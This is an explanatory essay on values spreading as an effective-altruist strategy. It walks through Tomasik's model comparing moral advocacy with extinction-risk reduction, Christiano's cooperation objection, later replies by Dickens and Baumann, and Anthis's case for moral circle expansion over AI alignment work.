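# Values spreading: moral advocacy as a way to influence the long-run future and AI

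## Tomasik's 2013 case for spreading values before reducing extinction risk

Values spreading, or moral advocacy, is the strategy of changing what people or their successors value in order to change how the far future goes. Most of its defenders come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The wiki on the movement's online forum defines *moral advocacy* more broadly, as any activity that promotes moral values which somebody considers beneficial. That definition covers the work of most preachers and campaigners in history. People in this debate use the term more narrowly, because they choose which values to promote by asking how those values would affect the far future, which they expect to hold far more lives than the present. Tobias Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), uses the two names interchangeably.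 The values he considers spreading include moral concern for all sentient beings, consequentialism (the view that acts are right or wrong because of their outcomes) and altruism in general.

Anyone who wants to help the far future faces a choice between making a long future more likely, by reducing extinction risk, and making that future better if it comes, which values spreading attempts to do. Extinction risk here means the chance that humanity dies out, or collapses for good, before it can shape the far future.

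AI affects the choice in two ways. AI alignment is work to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". Neither definition specifies whose intentions count or requires them to be good, so an aligned AI could still serve values that an advocate thinks terrible. Value lock-in is a state in which the values that govern the future become very hard to change, for example because AI systems preserve them. If that happens, the values people hold shortly beforehand could matter for far longer than any values have so far.

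The claim that spreading values is often more important than reducing extinction risk comes from Brian Tomasik's *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, published in April 2013. According to his biographical page, *Brian Tomasik*, he was a software engineer at Microsoft, working on Bing's search results, until 2013. That year he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on reducing suffering in the long-run future, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk.

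Tomasik's own ethics put suffering first, but he wrote the essay for people who disagree with him. He had mixed feelings about preventing extinction, because a humanity that colonises space might create suffering on an astronomical scale. For the sake of argument, he granted that a long future is good. His running example is utilitronium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, though he told readers on the forum where he first posted the essay that he was "not actually out to sell the idea". He argued that anyone who wants a universe of happiness should promote utilitronium before they try to reduce extinction risk.

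### Why survival is not enough

Tomasik's imaginary reader, Bob, wants as much as possible of some thing Z. Bob notices that a civilisation spread across the galaxy could make huge amounts of Z, and concludes that the most important job is to get humanity there. Tomasik compared this to AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's "giant cheesecake fallacy". A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of cheesecake, because somebody would have to want it. Likewise, Tomasik thought that most people find utilitronium boring or even dystopian, so a humanity that survives and prospers would probably build very little of it.

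Tomasik also argued that spreading values is more neglected than preventing extinction. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, for their own sake and their children's, and governments will spend billions to prevent it, while hardly anyone promotes utilitronium. When a reader asked where this spending was, Tomasik replied that much of it goes by other names, such as biosecurity and nuclear non-proliferation, and predicted that investment in AI safety would grow once AI systems began to get out of control on a local scale. The record since then only partly supports him. Incidents have multiplied, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still finds that investment in AI capabilities outpaces safety efforts, so a shared wish to survive evidently does not guarantee enough spending on safety.

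### The model

Let P be the chance that humanity colonises space, which Tomasik guessed is above 10% and perhaps above 40%. N people compete to decide what the colonised future will look like, and U of them want utilitronium. On Bob's scale, a universe of utilitronium is worth 1, an empty universe is worth 0, and a universe full of what everybody else wants is worth E. Tomasik put E below 0.001 because he thought utilitronium would produce happiness orders of magnitude more efficiently than anything other people would build.

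He offered two pictures of how the competition ends. Either each of the N people has an equal shot at deciding everything, or they divide the resources of the future equally. If value grows in proportion to resources, the two pictures have the same expected value. Utilitronium gets U/N of the future and other things get the rest, so a colonised future is worth U/N + (1 − U/N) × E. When U is tiny beside N this comes very close to U/N + E. Allowing for the chance that there is no such future, the whole prospect is worth

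P × (U/N + E).

Suppose Bob funds an organisation that raises P by X%. P multiplies everything else, so Bob gains

X × P × (U/N + E).

If he funds advocacy that raises U by Y%, only the utilitronium part grows, and he gains

Y × P × U/N.

Dividing the gain from survival work by the gain from advocacy cancels P and leaves

(X/Y) × (1 + E/(U/N)).

Survival work wins if this comes out above 1, and advocacy wins if it comes out below.

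In the simplest case, Bob sees no value in other people's futures (E = 0), and the ratio is X/Y. He is trying to increase the product of P and U/N, so he should work on whichever factor he can raise by the larger percentage. Tomasik thought an extinction-risk organisation with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to achieve X = 0.1%. A utilitronium organisation of the same size could plausibly achieve a Y of 1%, 5% or 10%, because a small movement needs few recruits to grow by a given percentage. Growing by 1% takes 50 recruits for a group of 5,000, but 500,000 for a group of 50 million.

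Percentages can mislead here, though. A new supporter adds about P/N to the value of the future whether the group has 5,000 members or 50 million. Setting the ratio equal to 1 and solving for the number of recruits, Y × U, makes this easier to see:

new supporters needed = X × (U + E × N).

Smallness helps the case for advocacy mainly by making the alternative look worse. A group that would get a hundred-thousandth of the future gains little for its own cause when humanity survives. The term E × N also puts a floor under the number of recruits, and the floor stays where it is however small the group becomes. (Recruits may also come more cheaply while a movement is young and the easily persuaded haven't yet heard of it, as Tomasik argued, but that is a claim about cost and no part of the formula.)

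In his worked example, N is 500 million, U is 5,000 and E is 0.0001. U/N is then 0.00001, E is ten times as large, and the ratio is 11 × X/Y. If X is 0.1%, advocacy breaks even at Y = 1.1%, or 55 new supporters. The table shows this case and three others, all with N at 500 million and X at 0.1%.

| Supporters now (U) | Worth of other people's futures (E) | Growth needed to break even (Y) | New supporters needed |
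|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 5,000 | 0.0001 | 1.1% | 55 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | about 1,000% | about 50,000 |
| 50 million | 0.0001 | about 0.1% | about 50,000 |

Tomasik expected advocacy to exceed the threshold of 55 by a wide margin. He could imagine an X/Y of 1/1000 for a group this small. With X at 0.1%, that means the advocates double their numbers, which would make advocacy about 90 times as valuable as survival work. At the bottom of his range, with Y at 1%, advocacy would be slightly less valuable than survival work.

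Bob needs about nine hundred times as many recruits when E is 0.1 as when it is 0.0001, even though the movement and the difficulty of preventing extinction are the same. The only difference is that he now thinks the future other people would build is a tenth as good as the best one. (Tomasik's shortcut slightly understates the number here, because each recruit replaces a share of the future that was already worth 0.1. Counting that loss raises the requirement to roughly 55,600.) If each organisation costs $5 million, advocacy breaks even at about $90,000 per lasting supporter when E is 0.0001, and at $100 when E is 0.1.

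The result depends far more on how good other people's futures are than on anything about advocacy. Someone who wants happy, free and interesting lives for their descendants, and expects most people to want something similar, has a high E and should probably work on survival. Tomasik's argument fits people who want something rare and see almost no value in the alternatives. Many kinds of people could fit that description, and his examples include an egoist who wants endless happy copies of themselves, a missionary who could fill computers with tiny minds that accept Jesus, and an enthusiast for proofs in number theory. If all of them took his advice, nobody would be left to work on survival. Tomasik discussed this objection at the time, and his later reason for disowning part of the essay was similar.

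The scale also leaves out Tomasik's own view. Its lowest value is 0, for an empty universe, but someone who prioritises reducing suffering may think an ordinary colonised future is worse than an empty one. E is then negative, and if its magnitude exceeds U/N, raising P does harm. Such a person doesn't need the model to prefer advocacy to preventing extinction.

### How far to trust the inputs

Tomasik wrote of reducing extinction risk by X%, but his formula takes X% of P, the chance of success, which is a different quantity. Suppose P is 40% and an organisation reduces extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, all of which becomes a better chance of colonising space. P then rises from 40% to 40.1%, a relative increase of 0.25%, and the number of new supporters advocacy needs to break even rises from 55 to about 138. If P is only 10%, the same reduction in risk is a relative increase of 1%,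 and the break-even number is 550. Tomasik's wording therefore makes survival work look weaker than it may be, by up to a factor of ten over the range he gave for P, though this matters much less than E does.

The opposite error is to assume that human extinction would leave the universe empty. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that another civilisation might take humanity's place. It estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. It also estimates a roughly 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos if nothing on Earth did. If one has no idea whether these replacements would be better or worse than humans, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than it first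 appears. In Tomasik's example, that would reduce the 55 recruits to about 14. These estimates are one author's guesses about evolution and aliens, and I would not rely on them any more than on Tomasik's.

Tomasik called his numbers "hand-wavy". X and Y are impressions of what a few million dollars could buy, and he cited no measurements for either. It is also unclear who counts as a supporter. N is the number of people seriously competing to shape the future, all with equal influence, and someone who agrees with a pamphlet may not be one of them. He conceded in a footnote that U/N should be the share of supporters in the far future, when people decide what to do with the galaxy, and that a rise in support today might fade before then. He still found it plausible that advocacy now could change that future share by a single-digit percentage.

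The concession in the footnote matters more than its placement suggests, because the formula leaves out persistence, the share of a present change in values that lasts until the far future is decided. If persistence is 10%, Bob must recruit 550 people today to have the effect of 55, and if it is 1%, he must recruit 5,500.

### Will people find the right values anyway?

One objection to spreading values is that wiser descendants will work out for themselves what is worth valuing. Tomasik answered that there is steady pressure towards intelligence and strategy, because all organisms have to cope with the same real world and those that understand it badly tend to lose. He saw no comparable pressure towards the things he cares about. Tastes in art, theology and music drift, and he thought ethics does too. A minority value that nobody promotes may well stay in the minority or vanish.

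This seems right as a reply to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings good values. It is a weaker reply to a reader who has no fixed Z to defend and would be content with whatever people came to value after learning more and thinking longer, even if that wasn't utilitronium.

The reply is also open to the objection that if values wander like fashions, a campaign in 2013 should make no difference to the values of a galactic civilisation. Baumann later compared the evolution of values to an ecosystem that returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, perhaps because each campaign provokes a counter-campaign. Tomasik accepted much of the objection and thought it very likely that entropy or Darwinian competition would eliminate our values. But he saw some chance that within a few centuries humanity would create a singleton, a single power with nobody above it, with mechanisms for preserving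 its goals. A singleton might not even be necessary if space is big enough for separate regions to keep separate values without conquering one another, though they would still need a way to preserve their goals.

His case therefore requires that advocates can change values now and that those values are locked in later, before the effect of advocacy has faded. Tomasik tried to keep lock-in out of the comparison by suggesting that a failure to preserve goals be treated as a kind of extinction and included in P, since almost everybody would want to avoid it. P cancels, so the ratio would stay the same. This works only if a future of drifting values is worth nothing to Bob. If he sees some good in it, survival work is valuable whether or not lock-in happens, while advocacy is valuable only if it does, so any doubt about lock-in weakens the case for advocacy in particular.

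Baumann partly avoids this problem by arguing that advocacy also recruits people who can act on their new values in the coming decades, for instance by helping to shape advanced AI. Their work might have lasting effects even if public opinion later swings back. The argument still requires some event with lasting effects to happen while the recruits are around.

Relying on such an event was speculative in 2013, but a later Forethought essay describes in some detail how it could happen. People have been unable to fix the values of later generations because they die, cannot choose what their children believe, and leave behind institutions that drift from their original purposes. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, might remove those limits. A dominant power could give such a system the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of it in many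 places, and occasionally reactivate the original to check whether its successors had strayed from that goal. On this account, the turmoil of history is weak evidence about the future, much as a spinning roulette wheel looks chaotic until the ball drops into a slot. The essay argues only that this outcome is likely enough to plan for, not that it will happen. It would also preserve the values of whoever held power at the time, so Bob's 55 recruits help him only if they, or people they have persuaded, have a say then.

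## Christiano's objection and the replies to it, 2013 to 2017

Each person Bob recruits shifts a small part of the future from someone else's plans to his own. Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI alignment researcher, objected to this kind of project in *Against moral advocacy* (2013), two months after Tomasik's essay. He meant campaigns to make people care more about animals, God, other people or their ancestors, in the hope that the new values would spread and eventually change how society uses its resources. He found it far-fetched that a campaign could do this, but his main claim was that success "would not be particularly desirable".

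### Enlarging the pie or fighting over it

Christiano pictured people with different values sharing a pie. Each can spend resources on enlarging the pie or on getting a bigger slice, and all would much prefer a world where everyone worked on making it bigger. Reducing extinction risk makes the pie bigger, while promoting utilitronium mostly changes how it is divided. *Considerations for growing the pie*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his argument at length and adds to it.

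An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose there is a 40% chance that humanity gets a long future, and two equally strong groups would each control half of it. Neither group values the other's half. Each can spend its one budget either on raising the chance of a long future by 4 percentage points or on advocacy that shifts control of a tenth of the future from the other group to itself. If both groups advocate, their campaigns cancel out. A group would score 100 if a long future were certain and the group controlled all of it.

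| | B works on survival | B advocates |
|---|---|---|
| **A works on survival** | A 24, B 24 | A 17.6, B 26.4 |
| **A advocates** | A 26.4, B 17.6 | A 20, B 20 |

A and B each score higher by advocating, whatever the other does. So both advocate and get 20 each, when they would have got 24 each if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which advocating counts as defecting. Tomasik's formula compares Bob's two options assuming that nobody else reacts, so using it in a game like this can lead every player to defect.

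Christiano argued for cooperation on the grounds that if you didn't know which group you would belong to, you would want both to work on increasing the total they could share. He also asked readers to imagine playing against a perfect copy of themselves, created X seconds ago and living its own life since. If X is tiny, the copy will almost certainly do whatever you do, so cooperating gets you the better result. He then asked how large X has to be before you defect, and whether it matters if the other player has already moved and you can see their choice. Such cases convinced him that he should often cooperate even without a realistic hope that the other side would reciprocate, and he thought the reasoning might apply even more strongly to groups.

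Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* examines the same idea, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, and extends it to civilisations elsewhere in a very large universe. *Considerations for growing the pie* likewise suggests that our choices may correlate with those of aliens in other universes, partly because they may be simulating us. Its author thinks this might greatly strengthen the case for cooperation, but doesn't know by how much.

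Tomasik had already rejected this line of thought in his April essay, because Bob's choice has too little connection with anyone else's. Even if every effective altruist dropped extinction-risk work overnight, he wrote, the chance of extinction would hardly change. He did allow that some people might imitate Bob. If nine friends with pet causes of their own did so, ten times as much survival work would be lost as if Bob had switched alone. In the optimistic version of Tomasik's worked example, advocacy was about 90 times as valuable as survival work, so it would still be about nine times as valuable after this loss, and the two would be equal only if about 90 people defected.

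Tomasik later changed his mind. In a note now at the top of the essay, he disagrees with it "insofar as it encourages defection on multi-agent prisoner's dilemmas" and credits Christiano's post. His stated reason is the strategic value of compromise, which doesn't require any belief about copies or aliens. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), written six weeks after Christiano's post, he pointed out that most competition is repeated. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, successful strategies began by cooperating and retaliated only when the other player defected. Tomasik conceded that a race to build the first artificial general intelligence is closer to a single game, though the competitors can still respond to one another at many points.

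Repeated interaction is a more ordinary reason to cooperate than superrationality, but it depends on other people noticing what you do. A movement of 5,000 people that nobody has heard of faces little risk of retaliation. Cooperating with people who won't cooperate in return is also risky. One commenter on the 2026 post argued that the biggest winners in real life persuade everyone else to increase the total while they arrange to take it, and suggested free-software licences and cooperatives as examples of protection against this. The post allows for spending something on one's own share and for defecting against those who defect.

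Christiano also gave a practical reason that should appeal even to someone unmoved by prisoner's dilemmas. Altruists can win approval and recruit help more easily for a cause that most people think is good. He considered this a large effect because much of what altruists can achieve depends on broad support from the rest of the world. Tomasik's formula does not include this effect. If many people find utilitronium dystopian, campaigning for it could make Bob's other projects harder.

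### When values are not opposites

Baumann took the objection to be that rival campaigns cancel out. He replied that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise total welfare. He therefore concluded that even purely promoting one's own values leaves people better off overall, unless the value systems are completely opposed.

That doesn't follow. If each of the two groups now thinks the other's future is worth a fraction E of its own, then when A takes a tenth of the future from B, A gains a tenth of (1 − E) and B loses the same amount. The stakes shrink as E rises, but the contest over shares is still zero-sum. With the numbers in the table, advocacy remains each group's better move until E reaches 0.375. Above that, survival work is better whatever the other group does, and the dilemma disappears.

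Two groups with exactly opposite values have nothing to cooperate about. If E is −1, each group's losses from the other's half of the future cancel the gains from its own, so neither benefits from increasing the total they divide. Christiano's argument requires values that differ without being opposed, which is the situation Baumann describes.

Baumann makes a better argument when he asks where the recruits come from. If an egoist becomes an altruist, altruists of other kinds may lose nothing and could gain an ally. This is a good defence of promoting altruism in general, but it does little to defend promoting utilitronium. Moral circle expansion, the attempt to get people to take into account the interests of neglected sentient beings such as farmed animals, falls somewhere in between. Michael Dickens (2015), in *On values spreading*, suggested that it might count as a kind of cooperation,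 because chickens have an interest in not being tortured. But he noted that chickens don't try to spread values of their own, so they cannot be partners in the game Christiano described, and their interests affect the outcome only if some human player takes them up.

In 2017 Baumann could find no counter-movement to effective altruism or to concern for animals, and he thought most people who disagreed with such ideas didn't see them as much of a threat. He also doubted that other moral movements were his main competitors, because few people are drawn to his combination of views. But he admitted that people often keep the values they encounter first or those held by people they respect, which gives groups some reason to race each other for converts.

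### Persuasion that people welcome

In the note on his April essay, Tomasik still supported using arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about. He wrote that people should welcome this form of values spreading, but that purely self-promotional values spreading wastes resources that could go to projects that benefit everyone.

Tomasik illustrated the difference with a campaigner against the death penalty. If the campaigner persuades people with evidence and sound reasoning, they become better informed, and most of them will be glad of it. This benefit is missed if we only count supporters, which makes the campaign look zero-sum because one side gains whoever the other loses. Deceptive images, ominous music and smears don't have this benefit. Two opposing lobby groups that rely on such methods would both do better to cut some of their spending and give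 the money to a cause they agree on, much as the philosopher Toby Ord had proposed in 2008 for charities on opposite sides of gun control and abortion.

The hard cases are people who don't want to change. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he would then kill people. Tomasik compared this with the case of a farmer who believes Black Americans should be slaves and doesn't want anyone to argue him out of it. By the farmer's own standards, even a purely intellectual argument harms him. Tomasik accepted this but replied that any compromise would go almost entirely against the farmer anyway, because his side has so little power. This answer is uncomfortable because it would work just as well against an unpopular view that happened to be right.

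Baumann similarly distinguished the part of advocacy that helps people reflect from the part that merely promotes a view, and thought only promotion was a problem for cooperation. This reply answers Christiano's point, but largely by agreeing with him. *Considerations for growing the pie* lists ways to enlarge the pie that include promoting good reflection, protecting deliberation and researching what is valuable.

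It is less clear that Bob can use the reply, because his calculation counts people won over to utilitronium, and people who reflect carefully may reject it. If he would stop funding the discussion once it began to go against him, other people have reason to treat it as promotion. Tomasik noted that even welcome persuasion may be far from the best use of the money.

### Compromise in place of victory

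Tomasik proposed bargaining over the future instead of fighting over it. He imagined two factions racing to build the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means eliminating most wild habitat. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and the winner gets everything it wants, then each can expect 50 on a scale where 100 is its ideal outcome. But perhaps the ecologists care mostly about species diversity and large, majestic animals. The welfarists could then remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with insects, which matter little to the ecologists, and still leave the ecologists with about 60% of what they want. Each side would then be certain of getting about 60, which is better than the 50 it could expect from the race.

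The terms of a deal depend on each side's power. In another of Tomasik's examples, the welfarists have a 20% chance of winning and the ecologists 80%, and a standard bargaining formula gives them payoffs of 34 and 88. Each side does better than it could expect to from a fight, but a stronger welfarist movement would have got more. Tomasik concluded that a small movement that expects to grow shouldn't settle too early for too little, just as the founders of a startup might refuse an early offer. Each faction therefore still has a reason to recruit before the bargaining starts, and the contest Christiano wanted to avoid can reappear at that stage.

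Some people also have little to gain from a deal. Someone who wants as much utilitronium as possible, and values each extra star as much as the last, is indifferent between getting half of the future for certain and a 50% chance of getting all of it. They may still have something to trade if they want stars and the other side wants planets. An agent who thinks one huge happy mind is worth more than two minds half its size would prefer to gamble. Deals also have to be enforced, which could be difficult once an AI makes one faction powerful enough to ignore the others.

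People who mainly want to prevent suffering are better placed. Baumann argued that they may not need to persuade society at large, because a small minority can secure the improvements that require the least sacrifice from others. His example is that most people care little about farmed animals, yet many countries require stunning before slaughter and have basic welfare laws. If future technology makes it similarly easy to avoid most suffering, a modest amount of concern could achieve a lot, provided it extends to all sentient beings. This answers Christiano better than the point about opposites does, because such small concessions barely reduce the shares of other people, who might even agree to them in advance.

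### What people would value on reflection

Christiano also cared about other people's values for their own sake. He was strongly inclined to give their values some weight where they would differ from his after everyone had thought carefully. Someone who shares this inclination has less reason to want a larger share of influence over the future for their own values, even if nobody else is willing to cooperate.

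In another 2013 post, Christiano guessed that a future decided by a bargain among humanity's long-term values would be, by his own standards, perhaps ten times worse than one run on his own values, and probably not a thousand times worse. In Tomasik's model that means an E of about 0.1, which is high enough to favour survival work and far above Tomasik's own figure of less than 0.001. This difference could explain a good part of their disagreement.

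Christiano's optimism rested partly on natural selection. He expected people who care about the distant future to gain influence over it, because they plan and save for it. He also expected their considered values to resemble his. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a later paper, challenges each step of that argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. If so, Bob can't simply assume that the right figure is 0.1 rather than 0.001.

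*Considerations for growing the pie* argues that if careful reflection would lead most people to agree with you, your side already has a large share of the future, and what matters is that the future happens and people get to reflect well. If reflection would instead leave people far apart, your side will get little whatever you do. On some moral views, much more is therefore at stake in the worlds where people would agree, so people who hold those views should act mainly with those worlds in mind.

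Even a small chance of such agreement greatly changes Tomasik's worked example. Suppose there is a 1% chance that everyone would come to want what Bob wants, in which case the future is worth 1 and his recruits make no difference. The expected worth of a colonised future then rises from 0.00011 to about 0.01, and advocacy needs about 5,100 recruits to break even, which is roughly the number it would gain in Tomasik's most optimistic case. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to expect only very limited agreement of this kind. But Bob can avoid the conclusion only if he is nearly certain that reflection won't lead people to share his values, and such certainty might give him reason to doubt those values.

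Dickens took that worry seriously. He believed he had thought about his values more carefully than 99.9% of people, but that still left about 7 million who had thought about theirs as carefully. Many of them disagreed with him, so he expected to change his mind about some things if he learned more. The 2026 post similarly advises readers to think of giving their friends power as giving it to well-meaning peers who may keep disagreeing about important things.

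This argument has no force for someone who doesn't care what they would conclude under better conditions. A commenter on Dickens's essay wrote that values spreading looks much less promising to people who want what other smart, rational people would want, and more appealing to people who think all values are arbitrary and care about the ones they happen to have. Tomasik's essay makes most sense from the second position, and no calculation will settle which position to take.

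### How long the change lasts, and what it can wait for

Dickens gave his entire 2014 donations budget to the Humane League, an animal charity, and directed his 2015 budget to Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses such charities. At the time he generally accepted that values spreading was the most important thing to fund. In September 2015 he wrote that he now favoured reducing extinction risk, though he wasn't confident and had believed the opposite about a month before he started writing.

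He saw no obvious flaw in Tomasik's mathematics but gave the argument little weight because its inputs came from intuition. He also thought Christiano was right that most of the effect would fade. Dickens quotes Christiano's estimate that winning over another 10% of the world would make the future less than 1% better through its effect on far-future values. Dickens reads this as a tenfold discount, the same 10% persistence that raised Bob's requirement from 55 recruits to 550. Since Christiano said less than 1%, the true requirement on his view could be higher. His estimate is a judgement with no measurement behind it. By itself it wouldn't overturn Tomasik's optimistic case of 5,000 new supporters, but combined with a 1% chance of agreement on reflection, it raises the requirement to about 51,000.

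Dickens wrote that it was hard to find out whether animal charities reduce meat-eating, and harder still to find out whether they lastingly change people's basic judgements about animals. Tomasik's point about small movements also weakened the case for these charities, because many people already care about animals to some extent.

Dickens also thought that preventing extinction was more urgent than spreading values. He put the chance that civilisation collapses in the next hundred years at perhaps 20%, while values seemed to him to be improving without special effort. He cited the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that human compassion has widened over time. He reasoned that if civilisation survives, people will have time to work out better values, and that many moral views can support survival. He acknowledged that value lock-in would make advocacy urgent, but thought extinction considerably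 more likely than a lock-in of bad values that left humanity alive.

That last judgement looks like the weakest part of his case. A commenter replied that if the chance of extinction is 20%, AI might favour particular values or hand most decisions to particular groups in most of the remaining 80%. Dickens answered that he hadn't considered this especially likely but now found it plausible, and that he trusted his own reasoning about the far future less as a result. If this kind of lock-in is about as likely as extinction, advocacy is also too urgent to leave until people are wiser.

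Dickens had already made one exception that fits this worry. He thought that persuading AI researchers to care more about animals might be the most effective thing anyone could do, and he knew of nobody doing it. Baumann was fairly agnostic about whether advocacy beats direct work on technology, which needs fewer people but can fail if they pick the wrong technology. He similarly suggested combining the two by influencing the values of the people who shape technology.

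Recruiting such people partly answers the point about fading, but not Christiano's complaint about groups competing for larger shares of the future. A recruit who makes a catastrophe less likely benefits everyone, whereas one who builds a faction's values into a powerful AI system gives that faction a larger share, perhaps permanently.

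## Moral circle expansion against AI alignment, 2018 to 2021

Dickens and Baumann had both suggested influencing the people who build powerful technology. Jacy Reese Anthis, who then published as Jacy Reese, considered a much broader kind of advocacy. In 2017 he had co-founded the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how to expand humanity's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a society takes into account. Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, tentatively ranked moral circle expansion above technical work on AI alignment. He chose alignment for the comparison because effective altruists seemed to favour it over other ways of reducing extinction risk. His two main premises were that the far future may be worth close to nothing on balance, and that hardly anyone was trying to widen the moral circle for the future's sake.

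### A future worth close to nothing

Anthis thought that powerful beings in the far future would probably use large numbers of weaker sentient ones as workers, experimental subjects, entertainment, or hostages in threats against rivals. Many of these minds might be hard to sympathise with, such as a sophisticated program that mines asteroids and has no face to show distress. He put the chance that the moral circle never reaches all sentient beings at around 5–30%, but added that he was "not prepared to justify" the estimate. He didn't expect factory farming to last, because it is an inefficient way to make food, and he agreed that moral circles have tended to grow. He was pessimistic mostly because of how bad the unlikely outcomes could be.

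Invented numbers show how much depends on this premise. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, after which the future turns out to be worth either +100 or −100. If the good outcome has a 95% chance, survival is worth 90 on average. One extra percentage point of survival gains 0.9, while shifting one percentage point from the bad outcome to the good one gains 1.6. If the odds are 52 to 48, survival is worth only 4, and the extra point of survival gains 0.04. Shifting the odds still gains 1.6, which is now forty times as much. (Whether the same money could buy either shift is a separate matter.)

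80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice to effective altruists, had argued that even people who doubt the future will be good should want civilisation to survive, because later generations can study the question and decide. Anthis replied that this argument depends on the optimism it is meant to support, since survival keeps bad options open too. He seems right that the value of leaving the decision to later generations depends on what those people are like, because if they don't notice that their mining software suffers, for example, they have no reason to switch it off.

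### The comparison with alignment

Anthis gave little weight to scale. If the worst future is as bad as the best is good, going from the worst to the best is twice as large an improvement as going from extinction to the best. He considered a factor of two small beside the tenfold and thousandfold differences that often turn up in such comparisons. The difference can also disappear, because a misaligned AI might create workers that suffer instead of leaving the universe empty, in which case alignment could also make the difference between a terrible future and a good one. He guessed that moral circle expansion would matter in somewhat more futures than alignment would, including those where AI develops slowly enough to make alignment easy.

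Anthis conceded that alignment seemed more tractable, guessing that technical research is generally easier than changing society. He called this the best argument against his position. He also conceded that alignment had the better track record. Alignment researchers had published technical results, whereas work aimed explicitly at widening the moral circle for the far future had only begun with the Sentience Institute, which had basically finished four research projects. He attributed much of that gap to money.

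Anthis's claim that moral circle expansion was more neglected than alignment depends on what one counts. The Sentience Institute was the only organisation he knew of in effective altruism that was explicitly committed to moral circle expansion, while several worked on alignment. But if one also counts groups whose work is valued by advocates of moral circle expansion, alignment had less funding. Animal Charity Evaluators and its top-rated charities had a combined budget of around $7.5 million in 2016, against an estimated $6.6 million for all alignment work. Those figures are ten years old and are no guide to current spending. A more durable argument, which Anthis borrowed from Tomasik, is that people have a selfish reason to pay for alignment, since a misaligned AI could kill them, but no such reason to pay for the welfare of asteroid miners.

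Without value lock-in, later generations can undo moral progress, whereas an AI that stays aligned does not need to be aligned again. In the essay, Anthis thought lock-in likely enough to weaken this advantage of alignment work. He also cited lock-in against people who would build safe AI first and discuss values later, arguing that designers might fix an AI's values, or that humanity might send out colony ships too fast for new moral ideas to catch up with them. In a footnote, he suggested that a wider moral circle could still have a partial effect if advanced AI arrives too soon for alignment research to succeed. That is doubtful, at least where alignment fails outright, because the designers' compassion would then have no obvious way to influence the system.

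He answered the charge that spreading values is uncooperative by saying that nobody had ever told him, "But I like to keep my moral circle small!" He saw a narrow circle as a casual habit that most people are content to change, unlike a religion. This is plausible for pigs and chickens, but he admitted in another footnote that people would resist including insects more, and simple computer programs more still. His defence is therefore weakest for the small, unfamiliar minds that matter most to his argument about the far future.

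Anthis acknowledged that most of these judgements were intuitions. He had first favoured alignment, but changed his mind after asking whether prejudice against animals and a wish to agree with his friends had influenced him. He listed 16 traits that might bias someone towards alignment and 17 that might bias them towards moral circle expansion.

### Does it matter what AI designers care about?

Gregory Lewis had offered the Sentience Institute $1,000 on condition that *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments there, he explained why the essay hadn't persuaded him. He argued that a wide moral circle among AI designers isn't necessary for a good outcome, because prejudiced designers might still build a system that learns values well enough to avoid copying their mistakes. Nor is it sufficient, because compassionate designers might be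 selfish in other ways, make technical errors or get caught in an arms race. He wrote that ranking the designers' attitude to other species alongside alignment research would require a doctrine of "AI immaculate conception", on which only people free from sin can create an AI that doesn't err.

Work can be worth doing even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good future, and alignment isn't sufficient either. Lewis granted that, other things equal, less prejudiced designers would make a better AI. But his list shows that many other things have to go right before the designers' attitude to animals decides the outcome, and each of these conditions reduces the expected benefit of changing that attitude.

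He also objected that if the values of AI designers are what matters, campaigns to abolish factory farming address the wrong audience, and "Start a petting zoo at Deepmind" would make more sense. He thought it would be surprising if the campaigns that help animals most today were also the best protection against an AI dystopia.

Anthis replied that these considerations made sense and that he had little to add beyond the essay. He defended starting with farmed animals on the grounds that they are sentient, vast in number and ignored by most of society, which made them a closer match for the futures he feared than pets or the global poor. The founders had considered focusing the Sentience Institute on digital minds, but they expected such a new charity to struggle for attention, while the prospect of meat grown without slaughter was generating excitement about farming. He feared that lobbying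 AI researchers directly would seem aggressive and provoke a backlash, and he doubted that advocates could shift the views of such a small group far from those of the society around it.

When a commenter asked why the same reasoning didn't favour wild animals, which are more numerous and more neglected, Anthis answered that he expected less of the suffering in future dystopias to come from nature, and that advocacy for digital minds was in any case more neglected than wild-animal work. These are practical reasons for starting with farms, but they mostly don't answer Lewis's point. The essay itself had called the argument for targeting AI decision-makers "fairly compelling".

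A later commenter gave a better defence of broad campaigns. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the AI researcher Stuart Russell proposed that AI should satisfy human preferences, with animals counting to the extent that humans care about them. Under that design, the system would take its values from the public, so the designers' moral circle would matter less than the public's. Whether Anthis or Lewis had the right audience therefore depended partly on a technical choice that nobody had yet made.

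### Would reflection widen the circle without advocacy?

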